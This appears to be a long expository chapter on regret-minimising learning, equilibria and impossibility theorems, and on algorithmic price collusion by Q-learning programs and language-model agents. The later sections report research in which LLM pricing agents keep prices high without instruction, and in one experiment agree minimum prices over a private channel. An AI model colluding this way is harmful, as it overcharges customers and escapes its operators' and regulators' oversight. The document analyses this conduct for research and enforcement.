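Suppose a delivery agent chooses between a north road and a south road each day, and the payoff from a road is 1 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked. Each road starts with a weight of 1, which doubles after every day the road is clear, and the agent chooses each road with probability proportional to its weight. On the first day, that probability is 1/2 for each road. If only the north road is clear, the weights become 2 and 1, and the agent takes the north road with probability 2/3. After a second such day, the probability is 4/5. If only the south road is clear on the third day, the weights become 4 and 2, and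 the probability falls back to 2/3. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) shows that algorithms in many fields are versions of this idea.

With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a growth factor of about 1.024, the method guarantees that the agent's expected earnings over 10,000 rounds are at most 59 below what the better action would have earned if used throughout. Over a million rounds, with a smaller factor, the shortfall is at most 589. This limit is only ten times larger for a game a hundred times longer, so the maximum average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as games get longer. The guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs, even one chosen by an opponent that knows the algorithm, as long as the opponent can't foresee the random draws.

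Step 3 is hard in practice because a seller sees how much it sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. Versions of the method for this case estimate the missing payoffs, but they learn more slowly because they sometimes have to try actions that look bad.

### External regret and swap regret

External regret is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more it would have earned by choosing the best replacement for each action and playing that replacement every time it had played the original.

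Ten rounds are enough to show the difference. A player uses action A in the first five rounds and B in the last five, when the actions pay as follows:

| | Each of rounds 1–5 | Each of rounds 6–10 | Total if used throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The player earns 5 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 15. No single action would have earned more than 10, so the player has no external regret. But whenever it used A, C would have earned 1 more. Replacing every A with C and keeping every B would have earned 20, so the swap regret is 5. The player made the same mistake in a recognisable situation, the rounds when it used A, but external regret is a cruder measure and misses this because the player did well in the other rounds.

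An agent can keep its swap regret low by running a separate copy of an algorithm like multiplicative weights for each action. The copy for action A learns what the agent should do when it would otherwise use A. The agent then chooses its action probabilities so that applying the copies' combined recommendations would leave them unchanged. Reaching low swap regret this way takes longer than reaching low external regret, and the difference grows with the number of actions.

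### What low regret guarantees

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain by ignoring the pattern and always taking one fixed action. If every player's average external regret shrinks to zero, the frequencies with which they have played each combination of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because a player's average external regret is what it would have gained per round by always taking its best fixed action while the others played as they did. If no player would have gained, the frequencies form a coarse correlated equilibrium.

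By the same argument, if every player's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the record approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. In either case, play may keep drifting within the set.

For some games this already gives a precise prediction. In the data-service dilemma, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, so each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to an agent's regret. Payoffs in this game run from 0 to 5, which raises the regret bound for 10,000 rounds from 59 to about 294. An agent using multiplicative weights will therefore cooperate in fewer than 3% of those rounds on average.

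Agents can have low regret and still do badly, however. Two agents with low regret end up earning about 1 each per round. Two that always cooperated would earn 3 each but have a regret of 2, because each would have earned 5 by defecting against a partner that kept cooperating. Regret is calculated with the other agent's recorded moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for how that agent would have responded.

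Neither kind of low regret implies a Nash equilibrium, because players at a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, whereas learners react to a shared history that can link their choices. For example, the agents of the two firms that gain only if they negotiate in the same format might fall into alternating between the two formats together. Each choice is the best reply to the other agent's, so neither agent has any regret of either kind, and each firm earns 4 on average, as it did with the coin toss. Each agent uses each format half the time, but if they chose independently with even odds, they would fail to match in half the rounds and each firm would earn only 1 on average. Those independent choices aren't a Nash equilibrium, since each firm would do better by always using its favourite format.

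Games in which one player's gain is the other's loss are an important exception. If both players in such a game have vanishing external regret, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

### Play that circles around its average

Averages can settle while the play behind them does not. Suppose two agents play matching pennies using multiplicative weights with a growth factor of 2, and each can see the probabilities the other used. Row starts with a weight of 2 on heads and 1 on tails, and Column starts with equal weights. Their probabilities of choosing heads then develop like this:

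| Round | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 21 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Row's early preference for heads gives Column a higher payoff from tails, so Column shifts towards tails. Row then shifts towards tails too, Column moves back towards heads, and Row follows again. By round 21 they have completed one cycle, and the swings have grown. Yet over the first 20 rounds, Row's average probability of heads is 0.49 and Column's is 0.54.

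The averages stay close to one half because each agent's weights reflect the running total of the other's choices. Column's tails weight rises relative to its heads weight whenever Row favours heads, and falls whenever Row favours tails. After 20 rounds the ratio between Column's two weights is only 1.2, so Row's preferences for heads and tails must have nearly cancelled out. A smaller growth factor makes the cycle slower and the swings grow more slowly, but it doesn't make the agents settle.

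If Row is the inspector and Column the firm, an investigator who looked only at round 16 would conclude that the firm uses the first site 82% of the time, but five rounds later the figure is 55%. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews similar results, in which averages can converge while the play itself moves steadily away from equilibrium, repeats itself or is chaotic. Some newer algorithms do settle in games of pure conflict, including optimistic mirror descent, which keeps track of the last two rounds.

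### What the impossibility results rule out

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) identifies an obstacle to finding a learning rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. The obstacle arises when the rule is uncoupled, meaning that the way a player adjusts doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. The player may still know its own payoffs and see what everyone is doing. Most AI agents with different operators fit this description. A pricing agent, for example, sees its rivals' prices but not their costs or instructions.

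Hart and Mas-Colell's proof uses a game in which three players stand in a ring and each wants to choose differently from the next one. At the only equilibrium, everyone randomises with even odds. Suppose player 1 has drifted to 51% while the others are still at 50%. This position is the equilibrium of a similar game that differs only in player 3's payoffs. If the learning rule leads to equilibrium in every game, player 1 must stay at 51% in that second game. But player 1 can't tell the two games apart, because its own payoffs and everyone's behaviour are the same in both, so it stays at 51% in the original game too. The same reasoning applies to the other two players, so none of the three corrects its own drift. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the equilibrium then can't attract nearby play.

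The theorem shows that no uncoupled rule that is smooth, deterministic and dependent only on current strategies can reliably bring play back to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if every game has just one equilibrium. It does not rule out uncoupled rules that reach correlated equilibria, or rules that reach Nash equilibria in particular families of games, such as two-player games of pure conflict and games like the duopoly, where discarding inferior strategies step by step leaves only one outcome.

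Players can also get around it with randomness and a short memory. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) describes a rule in which each player repeats its action if no player changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the players eventually reach one and stay there. Remembering only one round isn't enough in general. Even with two rounds of memory, the players must land on an equilibrium by chance and then repeat it by chance. With ten players, ten actions each and only one such equilibrium, the repetition alone has a probability of one in ten billion.

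*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that players don't know each other's payoffs. It gives a two-player game with three actions each for which no deterministic rule converges to the Nash equilibria from every starting point, even if the players know everything. The equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all possible strategies has no hole in it. A rule that carried every starting point steadily to the loop would have to do something like press a disc onto its own rim without tearing it, which is impossible.

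The result depends on three conditions. First, the rule must keep players where they are once they reach an equilibrium. Second, convergence means that some measure of progress falls whenever play is not at equilibrium and has the same value at all connected equilibria. Third, the game is degenerate, meaning that its loop of equilibria depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost any small change to the payoffs would remove. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that does converge by picking one equilibrium and moving straight toward it. They also prove a version for approximate equilibria that holds for a whole range of games, on the stronger assumption that the rule stops at every approximate equilibrium. In the 2022 paper, this version applies up to a possible gain of about 0.09 from switching strategies, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

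Players who head straight for a Nash equilibrium are hardly learning, since they must first find it, and that can be prohibitively hard. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue that this difficulty is the real obstacle to learning an equilibrium. They conjecture that a rule with easily computed steps that reached a Nash equilibrium in every game would imply a fast method for calculating equilibria, which most computer scientists think impossible. They prove that two families of convergent rules have steps that are hard to compute under standard assumptions. The general conjecture remains open, and they show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle it. No practical rule is known that always reaches a Nash equilibrium, although the possibility has not been ruled out.

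Chaos makes long-range forecasts of particular moves impossible, because small differences in the starting point grow until they dominate. If an error doubles every ten rounds, a mistake of 0.1 percentage points in measuring an agent's probabilities grows to about 100 points after 100 rounds, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only another 100 rounds. The numerical studies that Milionis and colleagues cite suggest that chaos is typical in games that are not purely competitive, and that it occurs in small games too. The guarantees about averages still hold under chaos, because they apply to any sequence of play.

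### Regret in language models

Language models adapt to the history in their context, though they don't run multiplicative weights. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well models adapt. In each round, the researchers gave the model its past payoffs and asked for the probability it would give each action next, without asking it to minimise regret. They tested GPT-4 and several other models of that period on changing payoff sequences, on six standard types of two-player game, and on 100 randomly generated games with three or four players.

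In most of these tests, average regret fell over the rounds, and in most of the games it was lower than for two standard no-regret algorithms. The models explained their choices by citing past totals or averages and tended to add some randomness, which is roughly how such algorithms work. Park and colleagues suggest that models could learn this from text that records people's good decisions but only part of the information behind them. They present this as a hypothesis because the models' training data is not public.

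Results were less encouraging in longer games. Over 500 rounds of random payoffs, with the history condensed into totals, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power of 0.85, compared with 0.60 and 0.52 for the two standard algorithms. At those rates, a game ten times as long would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about 7 and the algorithms' by about 4 and 3.

The models failed against an opponent that reacted to them. In one test, GPT-4 chose between two actions, and the one it made more likely carried a loss of 10 while the other carried none. A model that gives one action a probability of 60% loses 6 a round on average, whereas always playing the better action would lose at most 5. Its regret therefore grows by at least 1 a round while it favours either action that strongly. A learner can avoid this only by keeping the two probabilities nearly equal. Park and colleagues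 couldn't rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. These models are several generations old, but Foster's finding that current models still settle on a single action when they should randomise suggests that the weakness has persisted.

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) explains why good prediction may not be enough to play well against an adversary. It can be enough when the other side's moves are drawn at random. But an adversary chooses moves to make the model fail, so patterns in past data may not help predict the next move.

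How the operator presents the history also affects learning. On a sequence in which the better action first alternates and then stays the same, GPT-4 beat both standard algorithms when given the full record but did much worse than either when given only totals. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) treats the presentation as a design choice in repeated routing games, where the prompt can report payoffs or regrets and can include or omit other agents' actions. Two operators that use the same model may therefore run different learning rules.

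Park and colleagues trained small models with a direct penalty for regret, which needs no examples of correct actions. These models kept their regret under control in the cases where GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the approach to swap regret and reports that off-the-shelf language models still struggle with simple repeated decisions. Its training results are for single-layer models, so they show that such training can work in principle, but not that it works for a commercial agent.

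Agents also need many rounds to reach low regret. For multiplicative weights with two actions, average regret per round is guaranteed to be at most about 0.006 over 10,000 rounds, but only at most about 0.06 over 100. If an operator clears an agent's context or replaces the model every 100 rounds, only the weaker guarantee applies.

### Deployment changes what an agent was trained for

Retraining lets agents learn from much more data than fits in a context, but the data comes from the past. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the way developers build AI has a basic flaw, because training and testing treat the world as fixed. Once an agent is in use, people change their habits, institutions change their rules and other algorithms retrain, so the agent faces a world that its own presence has altered. The paper calls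 the resulting loss of performance the train-test-deploy gap.

They also describe a stronger effect, which they call self-undermining: changes that improve an agent's results on historical data make its results in use worse. Tax audits, one of their examples of institutions and algorithms adapting to each other, can show how this works. Suppose an agency's agent divides its audits between two kinds of tax return, A and B. While the split was even, 80% of evasion involved A. For every percentage point of audits that the agent moves to A, one percentage point of evasion moves to B. Score each policy by the chance that an audit and an evader fall on the same kind of return:

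| Share of audits on A | Score on old records | Score after evaders adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 90% | 74% | 42% |
| 100% | 80% | 30% |

An agent trained on the old records would put every audit on A and expect a score of 80%. It would get 30%, worse than the even split it replaced. The best policy once evaders respond is to put 65% of audits on A. At 70%, moving one more point of audits to A gains 0.2 points directly, because A still has 60% of the evasion. But it loses 0.4 points as evasion moves to the returns that the agency checks less. Trivedi and colleagues prove more generally that an agent undermines itself when the harm from others' responses outweighs its direct gain.

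The proof doesn't show how often this happens. In the duopoly, an agent trained while its rival charged 5.5 would learn to charge 4.375 and expect to earn 22.78. When the rival adapts and charges 4.09, the agent earns only 18.04. Undercutting less wouldn't have helped, though, because at a price of 5 the agent would have earned only 17 after the rival's best reply. Most of Trivedi and colleagues' evidence for adaptation comes from older technologies, such as satellite navigation and search engines. It shows that people and institutions respond to automated systems, but seldom that the response was big enough to make a better-trained system perform worse.

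They consider the objection that a sufficiently capable AI could predict the responses and allow for them. They reply that large deployments create situations without precedent, that people react to being predicted, and that there are too many possible joint responses to model. Their further claim that regret bounds assume limited change between training and use isn't true of the bound for multiplicative weights, which covers any sequence of payoffs. But that bound doesn't account for how others would have responded to a different choice, which is the kind of response their argument is about.

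Trivedi and colleagues propose testing agents against counterparts that adapt to them. The tester has to decide how the counterparts learn, how deeply each side models the other and which kind of equilibrium to aim for, and must keep scores comparable across tests. They say that no existing method meets all of these requirements.

### What a regulator can still predict

In games of pure conflict, such as the inspector's, the long-run averages of low-regret agents approach the equilibrium even if their daily behaviour never settles. A regulator can therefore predict average behaviour without forecasting each move. To check the prediction, the regulator should compare the equilibrium with a long record, preferably one that covers several full cycles.

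In other games, the coarse correlated equilibria have a range of payoffs. When the actions can be listed, linear programming finds the best and worst equilibria. For the two firms that choose a negotiating format, the combined payoff per round lies between 1.83 and 8. If both agents have low regret, their long-run average combined payoff must end up in or very near this range, whichever algorithm they use and however erratic their play.

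Sometimes the range shrinks to a single point. In the duopoly, a seller that charges p when the best reply would have been b gives up 2(p − b)² in profit. If both sellers always charge 5.5, each has a regret of 2.53 per period. Adding up both sellers' regret shows that the average price they charge can differ from 4 by at most

√(sum of the two average regrets / 2.25).

If neither seller's average regret exceeds 0.1 per period, the average price must therefore lie between 3.70 and 4.30, and as regret shrinks to zero, prices settle at 4. This makes regret a natural quantity to audit. But the prediction depends on both sellers having low regret, which isn't true of programs that learn to keep prices high, as some Q-learning programs do.

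If a regulator knows the agents' learning rule, it can also work out which outcomes keep coming back. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose using these outcomes instead of Nash equilibria as the prediction for a game. A combination of strategies is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. A theorem from the 1970s by Charles Conley shows that every deterministic learning process ends up among such combinations, so this kind of prediction is always available. It is less useful when the set of combinations is large. In matching pennies with very small learning steps, the set contains every possible pair of probabilities, and only the averages are predictable.

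## Repeated pricing: how learning agents come to keep prices high

Two sellers with low regret end up near the competitive price of 4, but regret is calculated as if the rival would have charged the same prices whatever the seller did. If a seller expects its rival to answer any price cut with cuts of its own, undercutting may not be profitable, and both prices can stay high. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times and can base each choice on what happened before. The theory of repeated games describes when the expectation of retaliation is strong enough to keep prices high.

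### How a threat can hold up a price

Suppose each seller in the duopoly charges 5.5 until either one charges a different price, and then charges 4 forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. While both charge 5.5, each earns 20.25 a period. If one of them cuts its price to 4, it earns 22.5 in that period, which is 2.25 more, but 18 in every later period, which is 2.25 less.

Whether the cut pays depends on the seller's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next period's profit relative to this one's. With a discount factor of δ, losing 2.25 in every period from the next one on is equivalent to losing

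2.25 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2.25 × δ / (1 − δ)

today. This outweighs the immediate gain, or at least equals it, if δ is 0.5 or more. The seller's most profitable cut is to 4.375, which earns 22.78 once, and deterring that takes a discount factor of about 0.53.

The threat is credible because 4 is the equilibrium of the market played once, so a seller whose rival charges 4 can do no better than charge 4 too. But the threat works only if the sellers don't know which period will be the last. If they did, both would charge 4 in that period, since no punishment could follow. They would then charge 4 in the period before it too, since the last period's price would be 4 whatever they did, and so on back to the first period. An uncertain end only makes sellers less patient. A 10% chance that the market closes after each period multiplies the discount factor by 0.9.

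Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level because of how they expect each other to react, without any agreement or communication. Sellers can also sustain prices other than 5.5. The folk theorem is a family of results that covers repeated games in general. In one version, if the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for any average profits that they could reach together and that give each of them more than the one-shot equilibrium. In the duopoly, lower prices need less patience. A discount factor of about 0.18 is enough for a price of 4.5, and sellers with a discount factor of 0.3 can sustain any price up to about 4.83.

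Charging 4 forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory shows which outcomes can last but does not predict which one a particular learning process will reach.

The theory does help show how easier switching between the two firms affects collusion, which the one-shot game left open. Easier switching lowers the competitive price to 3.25 and makes undercutting more profitable, but it also makes punishment harsher. The discount factor needed to sustain a price of 5.5 rises from 0.53 to 0.57, so the rule makes collusion slightly harder.

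### Delays and data sharing

These thresholds assume that a seller learns of its rival's price cut as soon as the period ends. If the seller learns one period later, the rival earns 22.5 twice before the price war starts. The cut then gains the rival 2.25 × (1 + δ) and costs it 2.25 × δ² / (1 − δ), so the cut is unprofitable only if δ² is more than 0.5. The threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Another period of delay raises it to 0.79.

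A service that shows competing sellers each other's current prices lets them punish price cuts sooner, which makes collusion possible for less patient sellers. This is a reason to limit what sellers can learn about each other. A regulator could, for example, require such a service to delay its data.

How much a delay achieves depends on how patient the sellers are in calendar time. A firm that discounts future profits by 10% a year would keep its price at 5.5 unless it could hide a cut to 4 for more than seven years, so a month's delay would not lead it to cut. A delay matters more for an agent with a short horizon, such as one whose operator judges it on this week's profit. Hiding rivals' prices altogether is a stronger measure, because a seller must then infer a rival's cut from its own sales, and if demand varies, it can't easily tell a cut from a slow week. But hiding published prices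 also makes it harder for customers to find the cheapest seller.

### What Q-learning programs learned

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reported the experiment that began most of the current debate. Programs started with no information about the market and learned to set prices by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method from 1989. Each program kept a table with an estimate for every price in every situation, where a situation was the pair of prices from the last period. Each estimate was of the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the price with the highest estimate in every later period.

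In each period, a program does the following:

1. It charges the price with the highest estimate for the current situation, or sometimes a random price. Random choices are very common at first and gradually die out.
2. It sees its profit and the new situation.
3. It replaces the estimate for the price it charged with (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the new situation).

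The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In their main experiment, Calvano and colleagues used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. With these values in the duopoly above, a seller can expect a total discounted profit of 20.25 / 0.05 = 405 if both prices stay at 5.5. Suppose that a program's estimate for cutting to 4.375 is 410. It makes the cut and earns 22.78, but the rival retaliates, and the highest estimate in the new situation is 370. The estimate for cutting becomes 0.85 × 410 + 0.15 × (22.78 + 0.95 × 370) = 404.6. This is less than 405, so the next time both prices are 5.5, the program keeps its price at 5.5.

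The market in the experiment had a different demand formula, with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a joint price of about 1.93. The programs chose among 15 prices, which makes 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each continuing until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. They measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the most the sellers could earn together. The average was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. The prices were less extreme than these percentages suggest, because profit changes little near its maximum. In the linear duopoly, sellers get 85% of the extra profit at a price of only 4.92.

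To find out why the programs didn't undercut each other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other typically cut its price too, and both then returned to their old prices over about five to seven periods. From a shared price of 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about 13%, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The program forced to cut first lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

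None of the programs learned a grim trigger. With so much random experimentation, sellers that punished every price cut forever would soon have been stuck in a price war. The programs also priced almost competitively when collusion should have been impossible, either because they had no memory of past prices or because they gave little weight to future profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, much of which could have come from the limited list of prices.

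The programs learned very slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average to settle at a mid-range setting. That is more than 2,300 years if prices change daily, or about 19 months if they change every minute. Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier, but they leave the time scale as an open problem.

### Language models need no such training

A language model has learned about price wars from its training text before it sets its first price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put models in the same kind of market and instructed each one in plain language to maximise long-run profit. The agents had access to all past prices and their own sales, and could leave notes for themselves. They were not given the demand formula or told that their competitor was a computer program. They quickly reached prices above the competitive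 level.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher ones, with profits close to the joint maximum. Neither version suggested colluding, punishing a rival or avoiding a price war, so an inspector reading the instructions for signs of a cartel would have found none.

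The agents often expressed concern about price wars in their notes. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the market to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more than it had the first time. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the original GPT-4.

These results do not hold equally for every model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, running 21 markets of 300 periods with each set of instructions. With the instructions that stressed long-run profit, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% exceeded the joint price. With the instructions that mentioned lower prices, only 29% ended above the competitive price.

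Agents that can talk to each other can agree on prices directly instead of relying on hints. In a pricing game that Anthropic reported in August 2026, three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices are weaker evidence than an agreed price floor, because competing sellers of the same product also end up charging the same price.

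How an operator connects a model to the market can also affect its prices. Bichler and colleagues studied a market for identical goods in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost. Language models that set a price every period from a full record of past prices could keep prices high. Models that instead updated a set of price probabilities from time to time, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. Because the two designs differed in several ways, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the data the models received. Still, an auditor who knows only which model and instructions a firm uses may misjudge its pricing.

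### When the sellers differ

Under a grim trigger, both sellers have to be patient enough. If one has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.3, the second will undercut any shared price above about 4.83. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They varied patience by changing the time horizon in an agent's instructions, and varied data by limiting one agent's access to its rival's past prices. These are the average increases over the competitive price:

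| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data and one with less | 7% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
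| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the theory. The larger and smaller models kept prices high because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Three sellers took longer to settle than two but raised prices by a larger percentage. The larger increase may be partly because adding sellers usually lowers the competitive price, which leaves more room above it. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the joint price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four.

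Keppo and colleagues think their results support enforcement against data sharing, including the US Justice Department's case against the rental software company RealPage. But their experiment took data away from only one of the two sellers. The results don't show how well a rule that hid rivals' prices from every seller would work, since it would leave the sellers equally informed.

They also suggest that regulators should encourage firms to use different algorithms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found that mixing vendors does not reliably help. Lee ran markets of four sellers for 200 periods, using the cheapest models from four companies, set to the least reasoning each allowed. On the same profit scale as before, markets of four Claude agents reached 79%, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents gained nothing, but customers did not benefit, because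 the agents' prices drifted above the profit-maximising level.

On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Compared with their members' single-model markets, mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive, and those that included Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down, were less collusive. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Two GPT agents among the four sellers were enough to stop prices from settling in any market.

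Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek when it shared a market with them. Those two charged a few cents less and took its customers, and once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. A regulator that fined only the first seller to raise its price could therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

### Punishment or faulty learning?

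A high price alone doesn't show that other sellers would punish a price cut. The sellers' programs may have failed to learn that cutting would be more profitable. This matters when choosing a remedy, because delaying price data weakens the threat of punishment but doesn't correct a program's mistaken estimates.

Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin (2023), and by den Boer and colleagues, showing that prices can appear collusive because programs explore too little. A program that stops experimenting too early may never discover a profitable price cut. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examines how Q-learning works internally. The published version concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on time scales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also criticizes these experiments for committing competitors to the same algorithm and starting them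 at the same time.

The price cuts that Calvano and colleagues forced are good evidence that their programs did learn to punish. In about half of the sessions in the main experiment, each program's final strategy was an exact best reply to the other's, and in the rest the loss from not playing one was usually small. The objection about time is harder to answer for Q-learning, but it applies much less to language models, which reached high prices within a few hundred periods.

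Financial trading gives a clearer case of faulty learning. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Large orders move the price against all of them, so they earn more together if each trades cautiously. When there was little random trading by others and prices did not track the asset's value closely, the speculators learned a form of punishment in which they all traded aggressively for a while after a large price movement.

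In other conditions the programs acting as speculators didn't learn to punish, yet still earned more than they would have in competition. This happens because a program stops placing a type of order once its estimate of the profit falls too low, and then gets no new results to correct that estimate. Suppose that an aggressive order earns either 30 or −10 with equal probability, so 10 on average, and a cautious order always earns 8. A program starts with the correct estimates, always picks the order with the higher one, and after each order averages its old estimate with the latest result. If its first aggressive order loses 10, the estimate falls from 10 to 0, and the program switches to cautious orders permanently. If the first order earns 30, the estimate rises to 20 and the program keeps placing aggressive orders, but two losses in a row will always make it switch. Every program therefore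 becomes cautious eventually, and when all of them do, they all earn more.

Less random trading increases collusive profits when punishment keeps prices high, but reduces them when faulty learning does. More patience also increases these profits under punishment, but makes little difference under faulty learning. An investigator who can rerun the programs could use these differences to tell which mechanism is at work.

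Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop an algorithm that was bad at maximising profit, so faulty learning should worry regulators less. Dou and colleagues reply that speculators have a reason to keep simple algorithms, because if one upgraded, the others would follow and the profits would vanish. But the choice to upgrade is itself a repeated game in which the first to upgrade would profit until the others caught up, so the argument works only if the others would catch up fast enough.

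Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, applied the forced price cut to language models. They copied a running market, made one agent cut its price in the copy, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. A rival may match part of the cut without punishing anyone, simply because that maximises its current profit. A seller doing this would match a quarter of any cut in the linear duopoly, and between 29% and 44% in Tran and Yu's market. Q-learning programs went well beyond this, cutting their prices by 1.3 times the forced cut.

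Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to higher profit. What a model learned depended on its training partner:

- When it trained against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its cost, which gave roughly the competitive price, and it ignored its rival.
- When its partner always copied its last price, it learned to keep its price near the joint level. It had learned that cutting doesn't pay, but it did not punish cuts itself.
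- When its partner kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts.

Two copies of the second model and two copies of the third earned almost the same profit, 96% on the scale used above. But only the third model could make undercutting unprofitable, and it did so in just four of nine training runs. Even in those runs it deterred only large cuts, and a cut of 5% or less was still profitable. No model learned to start a price war on its own, because models hardly ever tried one during training. These were small models, mostly with 600 million parameters, so larger ones may explore more.

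Tran and Yu found that only one of nine language-model pricing agents without this training, GPT-5.2 with the set-up of Fish and colleagues, punished price cuts. Only two of that agent's eight sessions had cartel-like prices. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. This is compatible with the finding that worrying about price wars raises prices, because an agent can keep its price high to avoid retaliation that would never come. Such a high price could collapse once one seller tried a cut and no rival retaliated.

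In trading, Tran and Yu's Q-learning programs mostly behaved as the faulty-learning account predicts. A more aggressive order was profitable, and the rival did not react to it unless there was little random trading. Even then, the reaction was too weak to make the order unprofitable. The bias disappeared when the programs also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed, as multiplicative weights does for every action. A developer with enough data to do this can therefore fix faulty learning, whereas a program that punishes price cuts has no such fault to fix, because punishing them maximises its profit. Some learning rules can also keep prices high without such threats or errors.

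### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adopting the software raised margins only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors.

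No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for abrupt changes in four kinds of behaviour, including how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test.

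Adopters might also differ from other stations in ways that affect margins; a well-managed station, for instance, might both buy software and earn more. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each station would. That share reflects the head office's support for the software, which should not depend on how well one station is run. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher if all had adopted than if none had.

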